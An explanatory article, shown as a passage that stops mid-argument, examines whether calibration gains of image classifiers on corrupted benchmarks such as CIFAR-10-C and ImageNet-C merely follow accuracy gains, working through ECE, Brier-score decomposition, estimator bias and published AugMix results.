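# Whether calibration gains under image corruption merely follow accuracy gains

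## What calibration under image corruption means, and what the dispute is about

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as frog, ship or truck. It also gives each class a probability. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, and its accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence are right.

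Blurred, noisy or badly compressed images lower a classifier's accuracy. They usually harm its calibration too, because confidence falls less than accuracy does. Some training methods partly reverse both effects, and a prominent one is AugMix, which varies the training images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) reported in *AugMix* that on corrupted images it cut classification error (the share of wrong predictions) from 29.0% to 12.5%, averaged over four networks, and one measure of calibration error from 23.0% to 8.5%. The dispute is over whether the calibration gain is merely a by-product of the accuracy gain, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes often scores better on calibration even if its confidence is no more sensible than before.

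### Measuring calibration

A classifier might label 100 blurred photographs, 60 of them with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 42 of the 60 right (70%) and 26 of the 40 right (65%), it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the larger group and underconfident by 5 on the smaller one.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

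$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can check this directly, since confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps:

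$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$. For the 100 photographs, ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Hendrycks and colleagues used a relative of ECE, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

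$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The example gives √0.025, or about 0.158. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the 20-point gap accounts for 86% of the ECE but 96% of the sum under the square root.

Unlike both of these measures, the signed confidence gap shows the direction of the error. It is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. In the example, the gap is 78% minus 68%, or +10 points, which means the model is overconfident overall. It is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence on the 40 photographs cancels part of the overconfidence on the 60.

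The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin, so figures from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

Good calibration does not make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class. With ten equally common classes, it would give each class 10% and be right 10% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example when they call calibration error separate from classification error. The two errors are separate by definition, but the example does not show how closely they move together in the networks people train in practice.

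Proper scores close this loophole. A measure is a proper score if a model gets its best average result by reporting the true probabilities. One of them, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For the confidences in the example, the Brier score is 0.242, of which the squared RMS calibration error makes up only 0.025. The remaining 0.217 is called refinement, and it would be zero only if every bin were entirely right or entirely wrong. A lower Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, from better separation of right answers from wrong ones, or from both.

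### The corrupted test sets

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are tiny colour pictures in ten classes.

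| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Corruption can be hard to notice at the lowest severities and can nearly destroy the picture at the highest. The true label stays the same at every severity, so a badly blurred frog is still labeled a frog. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing the benchmark, report that classification error for networks of that time rose from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C.

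Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 standard corruptions, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some studies use more than 15 corruptions in their evaluations. Ovadia and colleagues averaged over 16 types, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, averaged over 19.

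The ban on training with the test corruptions matters most for data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training pictures while keeping their labels. Common augmentations flip or crop pictures, and others rotate them or blend several into one. An augmentation that added noise would train the model on part of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore removed from AugMix every operation that might overlap with the benchmark, including changes of contrast, brightness and sharpness, and they used no noise or blur.

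A network can do well on synthetic corruptions and badly on the changes it meets in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks to study shifts such as a different scanner or patient population.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

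In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the networks of that time were overconfident even on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. A much older five-layer network was less accurate but had an ECE of 4.9%.

Their remedy was temperature scaling. Before a network puts out probabilities it computes one raw score for each class, together written $\mathbf{z}$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number $T$ first:

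$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)^{(k)}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence, while a $T$ below 1 raises it. Researchers choose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood (another proper score) on labelled images held out from training. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and accuracy stay the same. On CIFAR-100, this scaling reduced the deep network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

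That result already rules out the crudest version of the by-product claim, that accuracy alone determines calibration. Comparing the network before and after scaling is a matched-accuracy comparison, one between two equally accurate models on the same images, and their calibration errors differ by a factor of thirteen.

Temperature scaling is less effective under corruption, however, because researchers choose $T$ using clean images. Ovadia and colleagues found that with temperature scaling, ECE stayed low under slight corruption but rose markedly as the corruption grew. In one recent pretrained network, EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

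The relation between accuracy and calibration has also changed across generations of networks. Guo and colleagues concluded that calibration was getting worse as classification error fell. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found no such general trend in newer architectures, the best of which were both accurate and well calibrated. By 2025, Hekler and colleagues were describing current networks that are underconfident on clean ImageNet images. As corruption becomes more severe, these networks' accuracy and ECE both fall. Corruption raises their confidence relative to their accuracy, which offsets some of the underconfidence. Their calibration therefore improves as accuracy gets worse, the opposite of what one would expect if calibration gains were a by-product of accuracy gains.

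### Three readings of the claim

The claim that calibration merely follows accuracy can be arithmetical, statistical or causal, and evidence for one version need not support the others.

The arithmetical reading is that confidence stayed the same and only accuracy rose. Suppose retraining leaves every confidence in the 100-photograph example unchanged, but the retrained model gets 48 of the 60 right instead of 42. ECE then drops from 0.14 to 0.08. This claim concerns one before-and-after comparison, and checking it takes little more than the mean confidence of both models on the same corrupted images. If confidence fell while accuracy rose, the arithmetical reading is false for that method.

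The statistical reading is that, across many models, accuracy fully predicts calibration. To test this, one fits a line that predicts each model's calibration measure from its classification error, then measures each model's distance from the line. This distance, called residual calibration, is how much better or worse the model's calibration is than its accuracy predicts. Minderer and colleagues did this for the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. They also plotted ECE against classification error and found a strong correlation in every model family they studied, close to a power law in some. The curves differed between families, so accuracy explained much of the variation in calibration but not all of it.

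The same kind of argument came up earlier about robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks by how much their error rises between clean and corrupted images. They concluded that from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to the later ResNets, better results on corrupted images mostly reflected better overall accuracy. They also found exceptions, such as replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNeXt-50, which lowered clean error only from 23.9% to 22.9% but cut the relative measure of that rise from 105.0% to 88.6%.

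The causal reading is the hardest to test. It holds that a method improves calibration only by improving accuracy. At least one feature of AugMix could improve calibration in another way. Its training objective penalizes the network for giving different probabilities to an image and to altered copies of it. Because this penalty acts directly on the probabilities, it could in principle limit confidence without correcting any predictions. Whether it does so would need to be tested by experiment.

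A correlation across models cannot show that accuracy gains cause calibration gains. A training method might teach a network better visual features, which might produce both more right answers and more sensible confidence. Accuracy would then predict calibration very well without causing it. Minderer and colleagues also expect some correlation because random noise in a model's scores worsens both classification error and calibration error. A trend across architectures also does not show how one augmentation affects one architecture.

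Each of these tests needs accuracy and calibration measured on the same corrupted images, but published tables do not always report the two together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large pretrained models for satellite and aerial images, has a table that lists each model's ECE at every severity next to its accuracy on clean images. Readers cannot tell from that table alone whether a model's low ECE at severity 5 is due to higher accuracy at that severity.

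### Why the answer matters

A clinic might use a classifier to read scans and send every case below 80% confidence to a doctor. Suppose a new training method halves the ECE on blurred scans. If only accuracy rose, the same scans clear the threshold as before, and fewer of them are misread. This helps, but confidence is no better an indicator of a bad scan. When a scanner produces worse blur than anyone tested, accuracy will drop and the cases will keep passing at the old confidence. If the method instead made confidence fall as image quality worsens, the threshold has a better chance of working on scans that nobody anticipated.

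The answer also affects how to choose a model. If calibration reliably follows accuracy, a buyer can pick the most accurate model without comparing calibration. Minderer and colleagues offer some support for doing so. They compared two networks in a setting where the user can decline a prediction for a fixed penalty. One network had a classification error lower by 0.08, and the other had an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every fixed penalty they tried, as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of predictions. However, the calibration difference was tiny. On corrupted images, the RMS calibration error of two training methods can differ by more than ten percentage points, as it did for AugMix, so a result for a gap of 0.009 is a poor guide there.

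## Why higher accuracy lowers measured calibration error by arithmetic

On the arithmetical reading of the by-product claim, a training method raises accuracy without changing confidence. If the network is overconfident in every bin, this must lower ECE, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and that gap has narrowed.

### A floor under ECE

Take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, keep its sign, and add up the gaps weighted by bin size:

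$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A bin's mean confidence times its size is the sum of its $c_i$, and its accuracy times its size is the sum of its $a_i$. The binning therefore cancels, leaving mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set, which is the signed confidence gap.

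ECE adds up the same terms without their signs. Since the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values,

$$\bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \le \text{ECE},$$

with equality when no two bins err in opposite directions.

Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proved a version of this that needs no bins. The signed gap is the difference between two products. One is the share of wrong predictions times their mean confidence, and the other is the share of right predictions times their mean shortfall from full confidence. The absolute value of the signed gap is a lower bound on ECE. Their theorem also shows that ECE is at most the RMS calibration error, so the bound applies to both measures. For the 100 photographs of the previous section, the signed gap was 0.10, the ECE was 0.14 and the RMS calibration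 error was 0.158.

To see what one extra right answer does, it helps to write ECE in the form that *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m} (a_i - c_i)\Bigr|$$

Correcting one mistake without changing any confidence adds 1 to the inner sum of its bin. This lowers ECE by $1/n$ if the bin is overconfident, because the inner sum is then negative, and raises ECE by $1/n$ if the bin is underconfident. Six more right answers among the 60 overconfident photographs cut ECE to 0.08. Six more among the 40 underconfident ones would have raised it to 0.20, with the same accuracy of 74%.

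At fixed confidence, higher accuracy lowers measured calibration error only where a network is overconfident. Networks are usually overconfident on badly corrupted images, but the recent networks that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident on clean ImageNet would look worse calibrated if they gained accuracy there and kept the same confidence.

Cancellation also happens inside a bin. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that binned ECE equals the true ECE only if all the errors within each bin have the same sign, and is smaller otherwise. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the signed gap. Wenger and colleagues note that with the customary 15 bins, most predictions of convolutional networks fall into one or two of them, so they used 100 bins. When nearly all predictions fall into one bin, ECE is close to the size of the signed gap and changes almost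 point for point with accuracy.

### One gain from two sources

Suppose a network gives half of its corrupted test images a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 65% of them. It gives the other half 0.85 and is right on 55%. Mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.60. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30 in each bin, so ECE is 0.30.

Suppose a model has accuracy 0.60 and mean confidence 0.90 and is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE is 0.30. One training method raises accuracy by 15 points in each bin and leaves confidence unchanged, which brings accuracy to 0.75 and ECE to 0.15. Another method corrects no predictions but lowers every confidence by 15 points, which brings mean confidence to 0.75 and ECE again to 0.15. The signed gap is also +0.15 in both cases. As long as every bin stays overconfident, the change in ECE equals the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy,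 so distinguishing the two methods requires looking at those changes separately.

Accuracy also limits how large ECE can get when a network is overconfident in every bin. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so ECE is then at most 1 minus accuracy, which is the classification error. A network that is right 97% of the time and always reports full confidence has an ECE of only 0.03, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns that a predictor with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

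### Low calibration error without accuracy

A classifier can have a low ECE without being accurate. A ten-class network with random weights, for example, can assign close to 10% probability to every class. If its confidence lies between 0.10 and 0.12, its ECE is at most about 0.02, although its classification error is 0.90.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that a trained network can reach a low ECE in an equally uninformative way. They estimated the accuracy of a widely downloaded Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. On the other 40,000 images, they replaced every confidence with that estimate. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%.

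| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood (×100) | Brier score, all classes (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.14% | 9.42% | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| One constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Judged only by ECE and accuracy, the constant looks like the best calibration method of the three, but both proper scores show that it is not. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential calibration papers, including several on training methods, report mainly or only accuracy and ECE.

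If a network always reported 85% confidence and blur cut its accuracy to 40%, its ECE would rise to 0.45. The arithmetical reading is exactly true for such a network, because its confidence never changes and every change in ECE comes from accuracy.

### Splitting the Brier score

In a bin where every prediction has confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of them are right, the Brier score is $a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2$. Multiplying out and rearranging gives $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. Over all bins, with $w_m$ for the share of predictions in bin $m$,

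$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (c_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{squared calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_m w_m\, a_m(1-a_m)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Refinement depends only on how often the predictions in each bin are correct. Chidambaram and Ge prove a general form of this split that also covers the negative log-likelihood, and call the second term the sharpness gap.

Applied to the two methods above, the split shows a difference that ECE hides:

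| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.238 | 0.328 |
| Accuracy raised | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.208 |
| Confidence lowered | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.238 | 0.260 |

The calibration terms agree, and only the method that corrected predictions improved refinement.

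This version of the Brier score, which uses only the confidence in the predicted class, can improve when image corruption lowers accuracy. The refinement term $a(1-a)$ is largest at $a = 0.5$ and shrinks on both sides, so if heavy noise pushes a bin's accuracy from 40% down to 10%, its refinement improves from 0.24 to 0.09. A ten-class network that always reports 10% confidence and is right 10% of the time scores 0.09, far better than the 0.242 of the photograph classifier that is right 68% of the time. Fixing this requires the full Brier score, which sums the squared differences over all classes and gives the constant network 0.90. Chidambaram and Ge construct a starker case, a predictor that is always wrong but whose confidence-only score approaches zero as the number of classes grows. They advise computing the full score and using the confidence-only version just for the calibration term.

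### Noise that raises both errors

Accuracy and calibration can also move together because a third factor affects both. One candidate is random noise in a network's scores, to which Minderer and colleagues attribute part of the correlation.

Suppose a network assigns 60% probability to class A and 40% to class B on a set of images, and is perfectly calibrated, so A is correct for 60% of them. Noise then shifts 20 points of probability towards A or towards B with equal chance. On half of the images, the network now predicts A with 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. On the other half, it predicts B with 60% confidence but is right only 40% of the time. Accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%, mean confidence has risen from 60% to 70%, and ECE has risen from zero to 0.20.

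In this example, noise flips predictions between nearly tied classes, which lowers accuracy. The network also predicts the class with the highest score, so it tends to pick one whose score the noise has inflated, which raises confidence on close calls. A training method that made the scores less noisy would reduce both effects, so accuracy and calibration would improve together even though neither improvement caused the other. Minderer and colleagues did not test this argument by adding noise, and it cannot explain the differences they found between model families at the same accuracy.

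### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, looked for the common cause in the difference between training and test images. They start from an inequality that is true of any network:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + \bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr|$$

They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Training ECE is close to zero, even for networks that still misclassify many training images, and the calibration generalization gap, the last term above, is no larger than the gap between test and training classification error. Together these claims imply that a network that classifies new images about as accurately as its training images will be well calibrated.

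Most of the experiments used a two-class task, cars against trucks, from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. Some networks saw the same 10,000 images for 100 passes and fitted them almost perfectly. Others saw fresh images on every pass, so they could not memorise them. The bound held throughout training for all the architectures, which ranged from AlexNet to Vision Transformers. A ten-class version gave the same pattern.

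Among networks that had fitted a fixed training set, test ECE rose roughly in line with test error. Among networks trained on fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. One Vision Transformer showed both patterns during training. Early on, its test error was above 20% and its ECE was below 0.05. Its test error then kept falling while its test ECE rose, until the two were close. During this later phase, its confidence was growing faster than its accuracy.

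That end state is largely a result of arithmetic. A network that has memorised its training set reports almost full confidence on everything, so its training ECE and training error are both near zero and its test ECE must approach its test error. Carrell and colleagues note this in a footnote. The more informative evidence for their bound comes from earlier in training, when confidence is still spread out and nothing forces the two gaps to match.

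They suggest that heavy augmentation, like any other method that shrinks the error gap, will also tend to improve calibration. But they trained their own networks without augmentation and tested them on uncorrupted images. Because the error gap is only an upper bound, two networks with the same gap could also have very different ECEs. Two later papers, *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) and *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024), derive bounds on the difference between training and test ECE. These bounds rest on information theory and PAC-Bayes theory, a way of bounding test performance from training performance, so they don't prove the empirical claim that the error gap is the limit.

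### A bias that depends on accuracy

The discussion so far has treated ECE as an exact quantity, but researchers estimate it from a finite test set, and the bias of that estimate varies with accuracy.

Even in a perfectly calibrated network, a bin of 100 predictions at 80% confidence will rarely contain exactly 80 right answers. It may have 76 or 85, and both count as calibration error because ECE ignores the sign. Minderer and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for the squared version of the error. Let $A$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. With $n$ predictions in $m$ fixed bins, the expected estimate is

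$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{S}^2] = S^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Var}(C - A \mid B_i),$$

where $S^2$ is the true squared error of the binned network. Each bin adds one positive term, so the bias grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the size of the test set. (The paper also expands the variance in two places, and the expansions disagree in one factor, so the form above is the safer one to use.)

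In a narrow bin confidence hardly varies, so the variance of $C - A$ is close to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the bin's accuracy. Suppose two perfectly calibrated networks are each tested on 10,000 images in 100 bins. If the first is right about 95% of the time in every bin, its measured RMS calibration error will be about 0.022. If the second is right about 80% of the time in every bin, its measured error will be about 0.040. The true error is zero for both, but the more accurate network looks better calibrated. Below 50% accuracy, gains in accuracy increase the bias instead. Minderer and colleagues also point out that the confidence of more accurate networks tends to track right and wrong answers more closely, which lowers the variance of $C - A$.

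Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a set of BiT networks, which are large ResNets that differed in size and amount of pretraining. After temperature scaling, the points fell almost on a line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. Adding bins inflates the ECE of the less accurate networks most, which tilts the line towards better calibration at higher accuracy. Two studies that each fixed a different number of bins in advance could therefore report clean but opposite relationships. Minderer and colleagues judge ECE and classification error together, because the set of networks that no other network beats on both rarely changed with the number of bins.

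Measuring the bias directly requires networks whose true calibration error is known. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated such networks by fitting smooth curves to the outputs of ten real networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They computed the true error from each curve, then drew 1,000 synthetic test sets from it and applied the usual estimators. The bias grew as the true error shrank and was largest for perfectly calibrated networks. Bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than the more common bins of equal width. Reliably detecting a true miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500 the miscalibration had to exceed 10 points.

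Roelofs and colleagues recommend two estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin. The other uses as many equal-sized bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they used the standard 15-bin ECE to pick the best of three recalibration methods, they picked correctly for three of the ten networks, compared with seven when they used the second estimator.

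*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) derives, by approximation, that the expected estimate of binned ECE is at or above the true binned value and approaches it as the test set grows. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a margin that, when added to a measured binned ECE, provides a guaranteed upper limit on the true binned value for any network. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.024 for 10,000 images, the size of one corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test set. Averaging ECE over many corrupted copies makes the result steadier but doesn't remove the bias, because every copy's estimate is biased.

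Bias is far too small to explain the reported gain from AugMix, a 14.5-point fall in RMS calibration error from 23.0% to 8.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin, so by the lemma, the bias in the squared error is about one hundredth of the average variance within a bin. Accuracy was 71% without AugMix and 87.5% with it, so that variance is at most roughly 0.21 and 0.11, respectively. Removing a bias of that size would lower the error to about 22.5% without AugMix and about 7.8% with it. These figures are rough because the published numbers are averages over corruptions and four networks. The bias matters much more when two well-calibrated networks differ by a point or less.

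## AugMix and six other training methods on CIFAR-10-C

Telling whether AugMix improves calibration only by improving accuracy requires knowing how mean confidence changed, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not report in the AugMix paper. But their error rates and calibration errors set an upper limit on mean confidence for each training method they compared.

### How AugMix works

AugMix alters a training picture in three steps:

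1. It draws three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels, and applies one, two or all three of them in sequence. The result is one chain.
2. It builds three such chains from the same original and averages the resulting pictures pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to one.
3. It blends that average with the original picture in a random proportion.

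A long chain of operations can change a picture so much that it no longer looks realistic, and the blending limits this change. The list of operations leaves out any that resemble the test corruptions.

The network sees the original picture and two independently altered copies, and outputs class probabilities $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for them. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}}; p_1; p_2),$$

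where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, which rewards a high probability for the true class $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This second term is the consistency loss, and it measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree. With $M$ for their average,

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\text{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\bigr),$$

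where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "frog" 90% on the original, 60% on one copy and 30% on the other. The average is 60% and the penalty is about 0.14. If the network gives "frog" the same probability on all three pictures, the penalty is zero, whether that probability is 60% or 99%.

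AugMix's classification loss applies only to the original picture, where it pushes the network towards certainty. The consistency loss then pulls the predictions for the altered copies towards the same answer, so it could raise confidence on distorted pictures as easily as lower it.

### Seven training methods

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks (an All Convolutional Network, a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt) with AugMix and with six other methods:

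- Standard training only flips and crops the pictures.
- Cutout also blanks out a random patch.
- Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, which lowers confidence.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion.
- AutoAugment uses combinations of operations that an automated search selected for accuracy. For this comparison the researchers removed the ones that overlap with the test corruptions.
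- Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny changes that an algorithm has chosen to mislead the network.

The table gives means over the four networks, in percent. The last column is not in the paper and is the author's own arithmetic.

| Method | Classification error, corrupted | RMS calibration error, corrupted | RMS calibration error, clean | Highest possible mean confidence, corrupted (own arithmetic) |
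|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 23.0 | 5.7 | 94.0 |
| Cutout | 30.2 | 22.5 | 4.7 | 92.3 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 87.9 |
| CutMix | 30.3 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 89.3 |
| AutoAugment | 26.0 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 91.4 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 84.7 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 96.0 |

The last column follows from the inequality in the previous section, that mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the RMS calibration error. Standard training has 71.0% accuracy and an RMS error of 23.0 points, so its mean confidence is at most 94.0%. The inequality also holds for averages over corruptions and networks, because the average gap cannot exceed the average RMS error. The true values are probably somewhat lower, since mean confidence reaches its upper bound only if every bin is overconfident by the same amount.

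AugMix has an accuracy of 87.5%. If its mean confidence were also 94.0%, the gap between the two would be 6.5 points, less than its reported calibration error of 8.5 points. Higher accuracy alone could therefore explain AugMix's whole calibration gain of 14.5 points, which is smaller than its accuracy gain of 16.5 points.

In one of the four networks, the ResNeXt, AugMix raised accuracy above the network's mean confidence under standard training. With standard training, the ResNeXt had an error of 27.5% and an RMS calibration error of 16.4%, so its mean confidence was at most 88.9%. With AugMix, its accuracy was 89.1%. If its mean confidence had not changed, the network would have been slightly underconfident overall. If it was still overconfident, AugMix must have raised its confidence.

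These results don't prove that confidence stayed the same. AugMix's mean confidence could be anywhere from 79.0% to 96.0%, and standard training's from 48.0% to 94.0%. The AugMix results are consistent with the by-product claim but are only weak evidence for it.

### Calibration gains with little or no accuracy gain

The other five methods all have ceilings on mean confidence below 94.0%, though for Cutout the difference is too small to matter. Each method either lowered confidence or has a ceiling that standard training's confidence was already below. Adversarial training is the clearest case. It cut the RMS calibration error on corrupted images from 23.0% to 11.9%, while classification error fell only from 29.0% to 27.2%. Its mean confidence was at most 84.7%, so it lowered confidence unless standard training's was already below that.

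Standard training's mean confidence was probably above 84.7%. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 76.0% accuracy and 15.8% ECE on CIFAR-10-C for a larger Wide ResNet with ordinary training. If nearly all of that ECE was overconfidence, as is usual for such networks on corrupted images, the network's mean confidence was about 90%. This is only a rough guide to the four networks in the table, because it comes from a different network in another study.

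Adversarial training improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean images, where the RMS calibration error rose from 5.7% to 11.0% and classification error rose from 5.4% to 17.3%.

CutMix is a smaller example of the same thing. Its classification error on corrupted images was 1.3 points higher than with standard training, but its calibration error was 3.4 points lower, so better accuracy cannot explain the calibration gain.

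The strength of adversarial training seems to matter. Qin and colleagues used smaller perturbations, which lowered clean accuracy by only two points. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 76.0% to 83.9% and ECE fell from 15.8% to 10.5%. The accuracy gain of 7.9 points is larger than the calibration gain of 5.3, so accuracy alone could explain the improvement, as it could for AugMix. They also tested a variant that gives less certain labels to more heavily perturbed images. It classified only 68.9% of the corrupted images correctly, 7.1 points fewer than ordinary training, yet its ECE was lower, at 9.9%.

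An ImageNet result is a similar counterexample. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C̄, which has ten other corruptions, including plasma patterns and sparkles. One of these networks had a higher classification error than an ordinarily trained network (68.0% against 61.0%) but a lower RMS calibration error (15.1% against 20.7%). By the same arithmetic, its mean confidence was at most 47.1%.

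These results rule out the general claim that a method can improve calibration on corrupted images only by improving accuracy on them. They leave open whether AugMix in particular improves calibration beyond what its accuracy gains explain.

If a training method only made a network less confident across the board, fitting one temperature to each network on clean images should remove most of its calibration advantage. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10-C temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all the methods tested without changing their ranking, and that all the adversarial training methods had significantly better calibration. So their advantage is not just lower overall confidence. It could come from higher accuracy on corrupted images, or from confidence that drops more when an image is corrupted. The lowest ECE in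 the study, 1.3%, came from combining AugMix with a variant of adversarial training.

### Steady calibration as corruption gets worse

The AugMix paper's strongest evidence against the by-product claim seems to be its ImageNet-C result. Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. As corruption became more severe, classification error rose but RMS calibration error stayed roughly steady. If calibration simply followed accuracy, both errors should have risen.

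For calibration error to stay low while accuracy drops, confidence has to drop too. Qin and colleagues trained an AugMix network on ImageNet whose accuracy fell from 75.9% on clean images to 46.1% on corrupted ones, while its ECE rose from 1.5% to 4.9%. Its mean confidence was therefore at least 74.4% on clean images and at most 51.0% on corrupted ones, a fall of at least 23.4 points.

This is good evidence against the version of the claim in which corruption changes accuracy but not confidence. It is weaker evidence about AugMix, for three reasons.

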